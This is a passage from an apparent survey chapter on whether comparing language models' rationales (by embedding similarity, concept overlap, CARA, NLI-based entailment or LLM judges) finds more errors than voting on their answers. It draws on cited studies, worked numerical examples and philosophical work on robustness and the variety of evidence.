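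Similarity scores have no fixed meaning across studies. In *Disagreement as Data*, Tajik, Simon and colleagues (2026) had one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, play two roles and label short passages from maths tutoring sessions in each. They sorted 9,746 pairs of replies into the same four combinations. The average similarity was 0.957 between rationales for matching labels and 0.904 between rationales for different labels. Even the pairs they classed as giving the same label for divergent reasons averaged 0.92. Under Wawer and Chudziak's threshold of 0.72, nearly all of these rationales would count as similar. The two studies used different embedding models and tasks, so anyone who adopts this measure has to set their own threshold.

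Tajik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the similarity of the rationales and agreement on the label, and took this as evidence that the measure works. It is weaker evidence than it looks because the rationales argued for or against every possible label, so they contained the answer as well as the reasons for it. Two rationales that end in different labels will differ where they accept or reject those labels, even if everything else matches. The software also cut off rationales after 512 tokens, the embedding model's limit, which is a particular problem when the decisive step comes near the end.

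In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) compared models from seven developers. Each model read the question-and-answer part of 1,946 company earnings calls, scored it on measures such as sentiment and wrote a short justification. The models ranked the calls very similarly on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85, but the average similarity of their justifications was 0.69, which Boustanifar and Mansouri consider relatively low. In some cases, two models cited the same feature of a call to support opposite assessments. A measure of shared content will tend to rate such justifications as similar despite the disagreement.

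Negation alone causes the same problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. On average across the embedding models tested, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 51.57% of cases. Many of the partners were only loosely related, so this does not show that a negation usually scores higher than a good paraphrase. The scores for negated sentences overlapped most with those for pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the range for roughly equivalent sentences. The models tested include all-mpnet-base-v2, which Wawer and Chudziak used.

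*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result with another embedding model, which rated a reference answer to a biology question and its negation as highly similar. Cosine similarity is therefore worst at recognising contradiction, the one kind of mismatch that proves an error.

### Overlap of cited concepts

A simpler approach ignores the prose and compares lists of the facts or concepts that each model relied on. The usual score is the *Jaccard index*, the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items on either:

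J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Two lists of five concepts with one in common contain nine different concepts, so the index is 1/9, or 0.11. With two in common, the index is 2/8, or 0.25.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used this index on six separately trained models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the three to five clinical concepts that mattered most. Across the 15 pairs of models, the average agreement on answers was 81.2%, but the average overlap between concepts was 0.088. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of the answers with an overlap of 0.09. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can give the same answer for different reasons, and that a check on several models should require them to share concepts as well as answers.

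In the same study, Bolla and colleagues also put every question to each model ten times and compared the lists of concepts from repeated runs. The average overlap ranged from 0.03 for GLM-4.7-Flash to about 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini. An overlap of 0.088 between two models therefore can't show that they reason differently, because a single model's lists overlap about as little from one run to the next.

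The scores may be low largely because the models are free to choose and phrase the concepts. For a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini listed "Congenital Dysmorphic Features" and "Cardiac Anomalies". Another list might name the cleft palate and the blood vessel involved. Unless such terms are merged, two lists about identical findings have zero overlap. When Bolla and colleagues instead compared the full reasoning from the ten runs using cosine similarity, rationales that had seemed almost unrelated looked nearly the same, with scores of 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

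Differences in wording are not a problem when people and models choose their reasons from a fixed list, as they did in Machidon and colleagues' study of moral judgments. The overlap in chosen principles was lowest for scenarios about duties, at 0.235 between people and models, even though Claude matched the majority human verdict on 94% of those scenarios. The low overlap reflects real differences in what people and models selected, though not necessarily errors.

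Concept overlap can also miss a contradiction. "Atropine blocks M2 receptors" and "atropine stimulates M2 receptors" both yield the concepts atropine and M2 receptors, so they get a perfect score of 1.

### Matching the steps: CARA

Wang and Yang designed their measure, *CARA* (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment), to take contradictions into account. It compares only agents that gave the majority answer, and it has five stages:

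1. Split each rationale into steps, using its numbered items or bullet points if it has them and its sentences if not. Remove the line that gives the answer, and any step shorter than 20 characters.
2. Compare every step in one rationale with every step in the other. If an NLI model puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.7, the alignment is −1. Otherwise it is the cosine similarity of the two steps.
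3. For each step, keep only its highest alignment with any step in the other rationale.
4. Average these best matches within each rationale, then average the two results.
5. Average over all pairs of agents, and convert the result from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving.

For rationales *i* and *j*, stages 3 and 4 amount to

CARA(*i*, *j*) = ½ × [mean over steps *k* of *i* of max over *l* of align(*k*, *l*) + mean over steps *l* of *j* of max over *k* of align(*k*, *l*)].

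Suppose two agents recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat, each with a rationale of two steps, and the alignments are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | B1: The slow pulse explains the dizziness. | B2: Atropine speeds up the heart by stimulating β1 receptors. |
|---|---|---|
| **A1: The slow heartbeat is causing the symptoms.** | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **A2: Atropine speeds up the heart by blocking M2 receptors.** | 0.3 | −1 |

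The best matches for A1 and A2 are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The best matches for B1 and B2 are 0.9 and 0.4, which average 0.65. The score is (0.6 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.625, or 0.81 after rescaling.

The score does not include the −1. A2 contradicts B2, but its best match is B1, a sentence about symptoms, and B2's best match is A1. The score would be the same if A2 and B2 were unrelated, with an alignment of 0.1. A contradiction can leave a step without a good match, but it counts as −1 only when the step contradicts every step in the other rationale. This is less likely when the other rationale is longer, because the step has more possible matches.

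Wang and Yang's implementation appendix gives the threshold of 0.7 and the rules for splitting text, but does not change the best-match rule. They also report a separate *contradiction rate*, but describe it in two ways that can give different results. Their formula counts a step only if its best alignment is −1, so the rate in the example is 0 out of 4. Elsewhere they describe it as the rate at which the best-aligned steps are contradictory, which could mean pairing steps by similarity first and then checking for contradictions. On that reading, the rate could be 2 out of 4, because sentences as alike as A2 and B2 might have a cosine similarity of 0.85, which would make them each other's closest match.

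The published averages fit the second method better. For independent replies to MedQA questions, before any debate, the average similarity was 0.801 and the contradiction rate was 0.104. If about a tenth of the best matches were counted as −1, and those steps were otherwise typical, the rescaled CARA score would be about 0.81. Wang and Yang report 0.895. With no contradictions, the score would be about 0.90, so the rule that lets contradictions override similarity lowered the average by less than 0.01. The main score in practice measures similar content, and anyone looking for errors would do better to examine the contradictions directly.

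### How well CARA matches human judgment

Wang and Yang asked three medically trained people to rate how closely the reasoning matched in 50 pairs of replies, from 1 (misaligned) to 5 (nearly identical). Both replies in each pair gave the same answer, and the raters did not see the CARA scores. The raters agreed closely with one another (Spearman correlations between 0.93 and 0.99), but their average ratings correlated only weakly with CARA, at 0.26.

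The sample's narrow range partly explains the weak result. All 50 pairs had CARA scores between 0.76 and 0.98, and the raters found most of them well aligned. When Wang and Yang divided the pairs into three groups by CARA score, the average ratings were 4.00, 4.65 and 4.71, so the measure separated the lowest group from the rest. Still, with 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.26 is barely distinguishable from zero.

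Plain cosine similarity between steps did slightly better, at 0.31, but the difference is far too small to matter with this sample. The contradiction rate correlated with the ratings at 0.14, which is weak and in the wrong direction, since pairs with more contradictions should have been rated lower. So the test gives no sign that adding NLI brought the measure closer to expert judgment.

A stronger correlation would not have shown whether CARA can find errors. The lowest rating was for reasoning that was "fundamentally different or contradictory", so a different but valid argument could get the same rating as a false one. Raters were also told not to judge whether the answer was correct. An automatic measure could reproduce these ratings perfectly and still not distinguish complementary reasons from contradictory ones.

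### Mutual support between conclusions

Wang and colleagues' system, ProbeGuard, checks whether the concluding claims of the rationales entail one another when all eight samples from their model give the same answer. They avoid comparing full rationales because these are too long for the NLI model and share too much vocabulary.

A fixed rule extracts the concluding claim from the last five sentences. It keeps up to three that contain a word or phrase such as "therefore", "correct", "option" or "most likely". If none does, it keeps the final sentence. Wang and colleagues preferred this to asking a model for a summary because a summary might hide the inconsistencies they wanted to find.

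The NLI model then estimates *e*ᵢⱼ, the probability that claim *i* entails claim *j*, for every pair in both directions. The score is

RSE = mean over pairs of min(*e*ᵢⱼ, *e*ⱼᵢ).

Taking the smaller probability means that two claims count as supporting each other only if each follows from the other. Suppose three samples give pairs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and 0.2 and 0.1. The smaller values are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is their average, 0.4. With eight samples, there are 28 pairs to average.

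Wang and colleagues call this score *rationale semantic entropy*. The name is misleading because ordinary semantic entropy rises as replies diverge, while this score rises as they support one another, so a low value signals a possible error. They first tried grouping the claims and computing a true entropy, but on the most suspicious questions each claim ended up in its own group, so all those questions got the same maximum value of log 8.

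The two-way requirement also lowers the score for harmless differences in detail. "Atropine blocks the M2 receptors in the heart" entails "atropine acts on receptors in the heart", but not the reverse, so the pair scores low. Complementary claims also score low, since neither entails the other. A low score therefore indicates a lack of mutual support, which includes contradiction but is much broader.

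A more basic problem is that a concluding claim may not contain a reason. In Wang and colleagues' example, the question asks what a certain antibody does, and the extracted claim says only that option C most accurately describes its function. If all three atropine rationales ended with "therefore, atropine is the best choice", the extracted claims would support one another almost perfectly, even though the rationales give incompatible mechanisms. The rule sometimes also keeps sentences that explain why other options are wrong, so the score can reflect some reasoning, but it still compares the samples' stated conclusions more than the reasoning behind them. Even so, the score separated right from wrong unanimous answers slightly better than chance.

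### Asking a model to judge

A developer can give both rationales to another model and ask whether they agree, instead of calculating their similarity. This judge model can in principle recognise a paraphrase, detect a negation and distinguish an extra detail from a conflict, which similarity formulas do badly.

Wang and Yang had GPT-4o rate 80 pairs of rationales from 1 to 5, repeating each rating three times. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with CARA scores. The methods differed most clearly on the 30 pairs in which the agents had chosen different answers. CARA scored these pairs highly, but GPT-4o gave them only 2 or 3 out of 5. Wang and Yang attribute the lower ratings to GPT-4o detecting the conflicting conclusions. If so, its ratings partly reflected answer disagreement, which a checker can detect without reading the rationales.

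GPT-4o gave every pair the same rating all three times. This doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. Identical ratings were also to be expected, because Wang and Yang used a setting that left almost no randomness in the output.

As with the physics solutions, judgments of reasons are less reliable than judgments of answers. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared three sets of ratings, one of them by humans, with those of a fixed inspector. The raters decided whether an answer was correct and whether a failure belonged to a category called compositional collapse. The study measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

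κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the inspector on whether the answer was correct with a kappa of 0.854, and the human ratings matched the inspector's on 97.8% of 178 items. Agreement on the category of failure was lower, with a kappa between 0.049 and 0.348 for all three sets. In one comparison, the raters agreed 50.7% of the time when chance would give 45.7%, a kappa of about 0.09. These figures don't measure how well a judge would spot a contradiction between two texts, which is easier than naming a type of failure. But they mean that a judge's verdicts on reasons need separate validation, even if the same judge marks answers well.

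All four disagreements about correctness came from truncated text. In two of them, the human reviewer reported that there was no final answer because the review copy had been cut at about 4,000 characters and the answer came later. A judge that compares shortened rationales can likewise report a missing reason or a mismatch that it wouldn't find in the full texts.

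## The argument that mismatched reasons reveal errors

Even if it could be measured perfectly, disagreement about reasons would help detect errors only if models' reasons differed more often when their answers were wrong than when they were right. The argument that this happens extends the idea behind self-consistency from answers to reasons. Two models that give the same right answer have probably both found the facts that make it right, so their rationales should match. If they give the same wrong answer, they may have made different mistakes, so their rationales should differ. Mismatched rationales would then point to an error that voting cannot detect because the models' answers agree.

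This argument has four premises:

1. Right answers tend to rest on the same reasons, and wrong answers on scattered ones.
2. A rationale reflects what produced the answer.
3. The comparison separates contradictory reasons from reasons that merely differ.
4. Models share wrong reasons less often than they share wrong answers.

The argument's essential assumption is that right answers have matching reasons more often than wrong ones. Rationales that don't reflect how a model produced its answer could still help detect errors, provided that models justify wrong answers less consistently than right ones. Current similarity scores are bad at distinguishing reasons that contradict each other from reasons that are only different, but a better judge might do it well. How often models share wrong reasons probably depends on how much of their training data they have in common.

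Among the questions on which two models agree, let *w* be the share of wrong answers that have mismatched reasons, and *c* the share of correct answers that do. A mismatch multiplies the odds of an error by *w*/*c*, so it is evidence of an error only if *w* is greater than *c*. If the two shares are equal, a mismatch doesn't change the odds. If *w* is smaller than *c*, a mismatch makes an error less likely, and a reviewer should check the answers whose reasons match.

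Even contradictory reasons can flag wrong answers only if they are more common behind wrong answers than behind right ones. At least one of two contradictory reasons must contain an error, but an error in a rationale often leaves the answer unchanged. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a model's reasoning depend on one another, found that 79.6% of the errors did not connect to the final answer, and that another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct. The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues marked also included right answers with a false step in the reasoning.

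### Right answers can rest on different reasons

Correct answers can rest on different reasons, most clearly in mathematics, where many problems have several valid solutions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted solutions that people had posted on a maths website to 80 American school competition problems, grouping them by their decisive step. They counted 217 distinct strategies, an average of 2.71 per problem.

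Two correct solutions to the same problem can rely on different reasons. In one problem, a child builds towers of eight cubes from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out, and the task is to count the different possible towers. One solution uses the fact that every tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, with the unused cube on top, so there are 9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260 towers. Another counts separately the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, and gets 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. A checker that treated mismatched reasons as a sign of error would wrongly flag this pair.

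Yang and colleagues gave the problems to Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, four models from different developers. When asked for a single solution, each model answered at least 95% of the problems correctly. When asked for several different strategies, each produced between 110 (Claude) and 184 (Gemini) distinct valid ones. Together they also found 50 valid strategies missing from the human collection, most of them found by only one model. Separately trained models can therefore support the same right answer in different ways, but these results don't measure how often they do so without being asked, because the prompt requested variety.

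Without such a prompt, one model's correct solutions vary less in approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) selected 469 maths problems that allow at least three different approaches. They used GPT-5.2, which had matched human labels on 85% of a test set, to group correct solutions by approach. Sixteen correct samples covered an average of 2.3 approaches for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both averages fell to about 1.8 after a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers.

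This gives the argument some support, since one model's right answers use fewer approaches than the problems allow. But the averages don't measure how often any two samples differ. If sixteen solutions use two approaches, 12.5% of the pairs are mismatched when the split is fifteen to one, and 53% when it is even. Two separately trained models might also tend to use different approaches to the same problem, and their right answers would then mismatch more often than one model's samples do.

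### The same wrong answer can hide one mistake or several

The other half of the claim is that models give different reasons for wrong answers. This is plausible when their answers also differ, but a vote already catches those errors. The argument therefore depends on whether models that give the same wrong answer reached it through different mistakes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this with repeated samples of one model. Their training method treats identical wrong answers as the same kind of error, so they needed to know whether identical answers come from the same faulty reasoning. They collected 32 solutions to each problem from several maths competitions and grouped the wrong ones by final answer. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether pairs of wrong solutions failed because of the same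 fundamental logical error, ignoring differences in wording.

The comparison covered 127 problems with at least two different wrong answers, at least one of which occurred more than once. On 94% of these problems, solutions with the same wrong answer shared a logical error more often than solutions with different wrong answers did. In a check that did not depend on the judge, Liu and colleagues also found that solutions with the same wrong answer shared more three-word sequences.

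One of the problems asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a given parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. All 32 samples from Qwen3-8B found the two distances that give these radii, but many misinterpreted them. Nine samples kept only the smaller radius and answered 9, and four kept only the larger one and answered 41. Six found one radius, allowed it to be negative as well as positive, and added the two values to get 0. Liu and colleagues report that samples with the same wrong answer followed nearly identical reasoning.

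This is evidence against the argument. If a shared wrong answer usually comes from a shared mistake, the rationales behind a unanimous error will match, and comparing them will not reveal the error. However, the 94% is a share of problems, not of pairs. It would be just as high if, on a typical problem, 40% of the same-answer pairs and 20% of the different-answer pairs shared an error, and most unanimous errors would then still have mismatched reasons. Liu and colleagues plot the rates for each problem but don't report how often same-answer pairs share an error overall. The judge may also have taken matching final answers as a sign of matching errors.

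Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* that one wrong answer can have several explanations. To get realistic examples of faulty reasoning for testing AI tutors, they took word problems and wrong answers from an existing set of tutoring dialogues and had Claude Sonnet 4 write up to twelve explanations of how a seventh-grade student might have reached each answer.

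They then kept an explanation only if a small model, trained to continue a student's reasoning without correcting it, arrived at the intended wrong answer and a second model rated the mistake as reasonably typical of the age group. The second model then grouped the remaining explanations by misconception and kept one from each group. Of the 1,848 questions that still had an explanation, 52.6% had at least two with different misconceptions.

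Claude wrote these explanations on request, so they show that different mistakes *can* lead to the same answer, but not how often this happens. Some of the rejected explanations were clearly artificial. In one problem, Julia buys a packet of spoons, receives five more, uses three and has twelve left, so the packet held ten. Asked to explain the wrong answer 4, Claude correctly derived 10 and then subtracted 6 for no good reason. A model that has already settled on an answer might justify it in the same way, and two such justifications could differ without showing anything about how either model reached the answer.

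Different mistakes should also produce the same answer more often when fewer answers are possible. Suppose two models make unrelated mistakes and both answer wrongly. On a yes-or-no question, their answers must match. If there are four options and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, their answers match a third of the time. If the answer can be any number, they hardly ever match. Two models giving the same wrong number therefore usually suggests that they made the same mistake, but they can easily reach the same wrong yes-or-no answer through different mistakes.

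By this reasoning, comparing reasons should help most on verdicts and multiple-choice questions, and least on the open-ended maths problems that Liu and colleagues used. The result from Wang and colleagues fits this only weakly. On multiple-choice medical questions with unanimous answers, their comparison of concluding claims reached an AUROC of 0.587 on one exam and 0.613 on another.

### Different reasons as independent support

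Philosophers of science have long argued nearly the opposite, that different reasons for the same conclusion make it more trustworthy. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result *robust* if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving or measuring it. To support this view, he calculates that if each step of an argument independently has a probability *p* of error, an argument of *m* steps is free of error with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. Ten steps with a 1% risk each give 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the argument fails about 10% of the time. If a second, independent argument of the same length leads to the same result, both fail only about 1% of the time.

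Wimsatt concludes that a result with several independent derivations is more certain than even the strongest of those derivations. On this view, the two solutions to the tower problem should make a reader more confident in the answer 1,260, and two models that give the same argument provide less support than two that give different ones. He also warns of *illusory robustness*, which arises when people wrongly assume their sources are independent.

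The *variety-of-evidence thesis* holds that varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly than uniform evidence. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it has exceptions. In their model, a source is reliable with probability *r*. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports "yes" with probability *a* whatever the truth. They compared two "yes" reports from one source with one "yes" report from each of two independent sources.

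Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that a source is often unreliable because it is biased, and a biased source gives the same wrong report every time. The table shows what each assumption implies for a claim with a starting probability of 50% in the simplest case, where the sources report directly on the claim.

| Where the two "yes" reports come from | The odds of the claim are multiplied by | Probability if *r* = *a* = 0.5 | Probability if *r* = *a* = 0.2 |
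|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | (1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*))² | 90% | 84% |
| One source, random when unreliable | 1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*²) | 83% | 88% |
| One source, biased when unreliable | 1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*) | 75% | 69% |

When *r* and *a* are both 0.2, two "yes" reports from the randomly failing source are stronger evidence than one from each of two independent sources. If the source were unreliable, it would rarely report "yes" twice, so two "yes" reports are good evidence that it is reliable. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, this exception occurs whenever 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. It disappears if unreliable sources are biased, because the second report from the same source then adds nothing to the first.

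A language model can fail randomly or systematically. Confabulations vary from sample to sample, while a misconception learned in training appears in every sample. Errors behind unanimous answers are mostly systematic, so Claveau's assumption of bias suits them better. An argument can be treated as a source. If two models give the same flawed argument, the second adds little support for the answer, whereas a different, independent argument adds a good deal.

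A second reason can also lower confidence in a claim. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives an example, adapted here to medicine. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each of two signs occurs in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. A source that is reliable 75% of the time reports the first sign, which raises the probability of disease to 79%. If the source is biased when unreliable, repeating this report leaves the probability at 79%. If the source instead reports the second sign as well, the probability falls to 67%. Even patients with the disease seldom have both signs, so the more likely explanation is now that the source reports signs whether or not they are present.

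A language model that can argue for any answer resembles such a source. Claveau and Grenier call the variety-of-evidence thesis at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes and Destercke found further exceptions when the probabilities themselves are uncertain (*On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, 2025).

Different reasons for the same answer are reassuring only if they are independent, which a checker can't establish by reading them. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish evidence that depends on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent, and argue that the first kind of independence is not enough. Two models might both choose a drug because it is most often mentioned with a disease, then justify the choice differently, one by a guideline and the other by a mechanism. Their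 rationales would look like separate support, although a single association produced both answers.

Whether mismatched reasons count for or against an answer depends on how they differ. Complementary reasons can independently support the answer, but contradictory ones cannot, and they are evidence of a mistake. If a detector gives both kinds of mismatch the same score, that score could accompany either a right or a wrong answer.

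### What reasons can add to answers

An ideal detector would have the exact probability of error for every combination of answers and rationales, so it could use mismatched reasons whether they turned out to be alarming or reassuring. If they were reassuring, it would send the answers with matching reasons for review. It could also ignore the rationales and follow any rule based on the answers alone. Its best rule therefore catches at least as many errors, on average, as the best answers-only rule with the same number of answers reviewed. It can catch more only if rationales differ systematically between right and wrong answers that look the same in a vote.

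This guarantee does not apply to a detector that uses reasons *instead* of answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. With the final attribution removed, the rationales in these pairs were still 96% as similar as those in pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. The opposite answers show that something went wrong in each of the 71 cases, but a similarity score for the reasoning would barely reflect it.

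The guarantee also doesn't cover a detector that reduces two rationales to a crude score, because the score can discard the detail that matters. Liu and colleagues compared 403 pairs of solutions to competition problems in which Qwen3-8B had reached different answers. The embeddings of the full reasoning had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 308 pairs (76%). On one geometry problem, 27 of 32 samples gave the correct answer, 504, while others gave 48 and 424. Solutions with these three answers had similarities of at least 0.997.

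Crude similarity scores can also rate matching reasons as different. When Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the approach, word overlap and embeddings both rated pairs with the same approach as further apart than pairs with different approaches. A detector built on such a score can miss real conflicts and flag paraphrases on the same set of questions.

An invented example shows what a useful but imperfect comparison of reasons could add. Models A and B, trained separately, answer 1,000 questions, and reviewers want to find A's errors. The models agree on 800 questions, and 80 of these shared answers are wrong. They disagree on the other 200, and A is wrong on 120 of those, so A makes 200 errors in all. Among the 800 agreements, the reasons are distributed as follows:

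| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mismatch | 48 | 216 | 264 | 18% |
| Reasons match | 32 | 504 | 536 | 6% |
| All agreements | 80 | 720 | 800 | 10% |

Here *w* is 48/80, or 60%, and *c* is 216/720, or 30%. A mismatch doubles the odds of an error from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 18%. Most of the flagged answers are still right, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones among the agreements.

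If reviewers check only the 200 disagreements, they catch 120 of A's 200 errors, a recall of 60%. If they also check the 264 agreements with mismatched reasons, they catch another 48, and recall rises to 84%. But they now have to review 464 answers instead of 200, and checking more answers would catch more errors even if they picked the extra ones at random. A fair comparison therefore holds the number of reviews fixed:

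| What the reviewers check | Reviews | A's errors caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 200 | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Disagreements and 264 random agreements | 464 | about 146 | 73% | 32% |
| Disagreements and 264 agreements with mismatched reasons | 464 | 168 | 84% | 36% |

More than half of the apparent gain of 24 percentage points comes from the extra reviewing, and comparing reasons accounts for about 11 points. With time for only 200 reviews, comparing reasons would not help, because reviewing a flagged agreement instead of a disagreement would lower the chance of finding an error from 60% to 18%.

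If mismatched reasons were more common when the agreed answer was right, checking those answers would catch fewer errors than checking the same number of agreements at random. Suppose the reasons again mismatched on 264 agreements, but only 20 of those answers were wrong and 244 were right. Checking them along with the disagreements would catch 140 errors, fewer than the 146 expected if the 264 agreements were picked at random. Recall would still rise from 60% to 70%, so a study that reported only recall before and after would make a harmful signal look useful.

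Using reasons alone would be worse. Suppose the rationales matched, by a similarity score, on 150 of the 200 disagreements, about the proportion that Liu and colleagues found for near-identical embeddings, and that A was wrong on 60% of the other 50. With the original figures for the agreements, a reviewer who checked every mismatch would read 314 answers and catch 78 errors, 30 among the disagreements and 48 among the agreements. Comparing the answers catches 120 errors with 200 reviews.

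Choosing the extra reviews at random is also a weak baseline. The computation used to compare rationales could instead produce an answer from a third model. If that model disagreed with 40 of the 80 wrong answers that the first two models agreed on, and with 72 of the 720 right ones, checking those 112 answers would catch 40 errors, compared with about 20 from checking 112 answers with mismatched reasons.

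## Direct tests of reasons against answers

An ideal test of which kind of disagreement finds more errors would use answers and rationales from separately trained models and have experts grade the answers. Researchers have run parts of this test, but mostly with several samples or prompted roles of one model, and some studies tried to predict something other than error.

### Adding rationales to the vote

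*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a direct test of reasons against answers, using five samples from one model at a time. It covered about 38,300 majority answers to questions about maths, physics, common sense and general knowledge, about 18,100 of them wrong. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, are all much weaker than current ones.

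The baseline counts how many of the five sampled replies gave the majority answer. The proposed method averages this count, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with a score for how well the replies support one another. To compare two replies, it uses an NLI model to find, for each sentence in the second, the sentence in the first that best supports it. Support is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and the pair's score is that of the least supported sentence in the second reply. A low score can therefore mean that one reply contradicts the other, or only that it contains something the other leaves out.

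In one example, the model had to give the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four samples answered American, and one gave the correct answer, Canadian. The wrong answer would have passed on the vote alone, but the rationales conflicted on who the actor was, and the combined score flagged the majority answer.

Adding the comparison of replies raised the F1 score by about five percentage points on average, and it helped every model on every dataset. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so it is high only when both are high. Part of the gain probably comes from flagging more answers. On questions without fixed options, the baseline missed many errors because it flagged an answer only if fewer than three of the five samples gave it. A looser rule could have raised its F1 too. The area under the precision-recall curve, which avoids this problem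 by covering every possible threshold, rose by about three points.

In theory, comparing reasons should help most on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but the results don't clearly show this. The area under the precision-recall curve rose by an average of 3.1 points on the four datasets with fixed options and 2.8 points on the four without.

The method also cannot catch unanimous errors on questions without fixed options, because it flags only answers that score below 0. The score is the average of the rescaled vote count, which is 1 when all five samples agree, and the score for mutual support, which is always above −1. A unanimous answer therefore always scores above 0. Any errors the method found that the vote missed must have had three or four votes out of five.

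On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the combined score caught 68 wrong GPT-4 answers that the vote missed, but it also flagged 53 correct answers that the vote had passed. Xu and colleagues read those 53 false alarms and found that the rationales did conflict in 14, some rationales contained extra correct information in another 14, the NLI model had made a mistake in 18, and the samples had reached the right answer by different routes in 7. So about three-quarters of the false alarms came from harmless differences or NLI mistakes, and a better judge might have avoided many of them.

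Xu and colleagues also tested parts of their score separately, which allows a more direct comparison of votes and rationales. These are average F1 scores, in percent, over five models on two datasets of general-knowledge questions:

| What the score uses | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 72.8 | 62.8 |
| Comparison of full replies | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| Vote count and comparison of replies without their final answers | 75.9 | 67.5 |
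| Vote count and comparison of full replies | 79.8 | 71.0 |

Comparing full replies did better than counting votes. But full replies include the answers, so differences between answers also lower the measured consistency. With the final answers removed from the text, the gain from adding the comparison to the vote fell from 7.0 points to 3.1 on HotpotQA and from 8.2 to 4.8 on 2WikiMultihop. The remaining gain is evidence that the reasons themselves help.

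Two earlier methods that compare whole replies, SelfCheckGPT and HaloCheck, did worse on GSM8K than counting votes. Their average areas under the precision-recall curve were 36% and 33%, compared with 58% for counting votes and 61% for the combined score.

Xu and colleagues also used the combined score to correct answers, in a system that retrieves evidence and rewrites the reasoning behind flagged answers. Replacing the vote count with the combined score raised GPT-4's accuracy from 49.7% to 52.6% on HotpotQA and from 60.6% to 63.4% on 2WikiMultihop. The system had almost perfect evidence to work from, though, and some of the improvement may again come from flagging more answers.

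### When every sample agrees

Wang and colleagues' ProbeGuard system covers unanimous errors. With eight samples from Qwen3-8B, its rationale score alone had an AUROC of 0.587 on unanimous votes in MedQA and 0.613 on unanimous votes on the medical questions in MMLU-Pro.

The rationales therefore contain some information that the votes lack, but signals computed without comparing rationales did at least as well. On unanimous votes, the average probability that the model gave to the words in its replies had an AUROC of 0.680, and the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.599.

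Wang and colleagues also report a much larger difference, an AUROC of 0.696 against 0.512 for agreement, but this covers all MedQA questions and uses far more than the rationales. The system they studied takes eight samples and, if the answers disagree, retrieves medical documents and samples again, until all the answers match or it has completed eight rounds. Most questions end in complete agreement, whether the answer is right or wrong, so agreement in the final round is a very weak baseline. The 0.696 comes from combining 34 features of the whole process, such as how quickly the samples converged, which documents the system retrieved and how well the rationales supported one another.

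The spread of answers in the first round is a fairer baseline. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on three medical benchmarks:

| Signal | MedQA | MMLU-Pro medicine | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the final round | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.507 |
| Spread of answers in the first round | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.641 |
| Combined score without rationale features | 0.682 | 0.674 | 0.645 |
| Combined score | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.659 |

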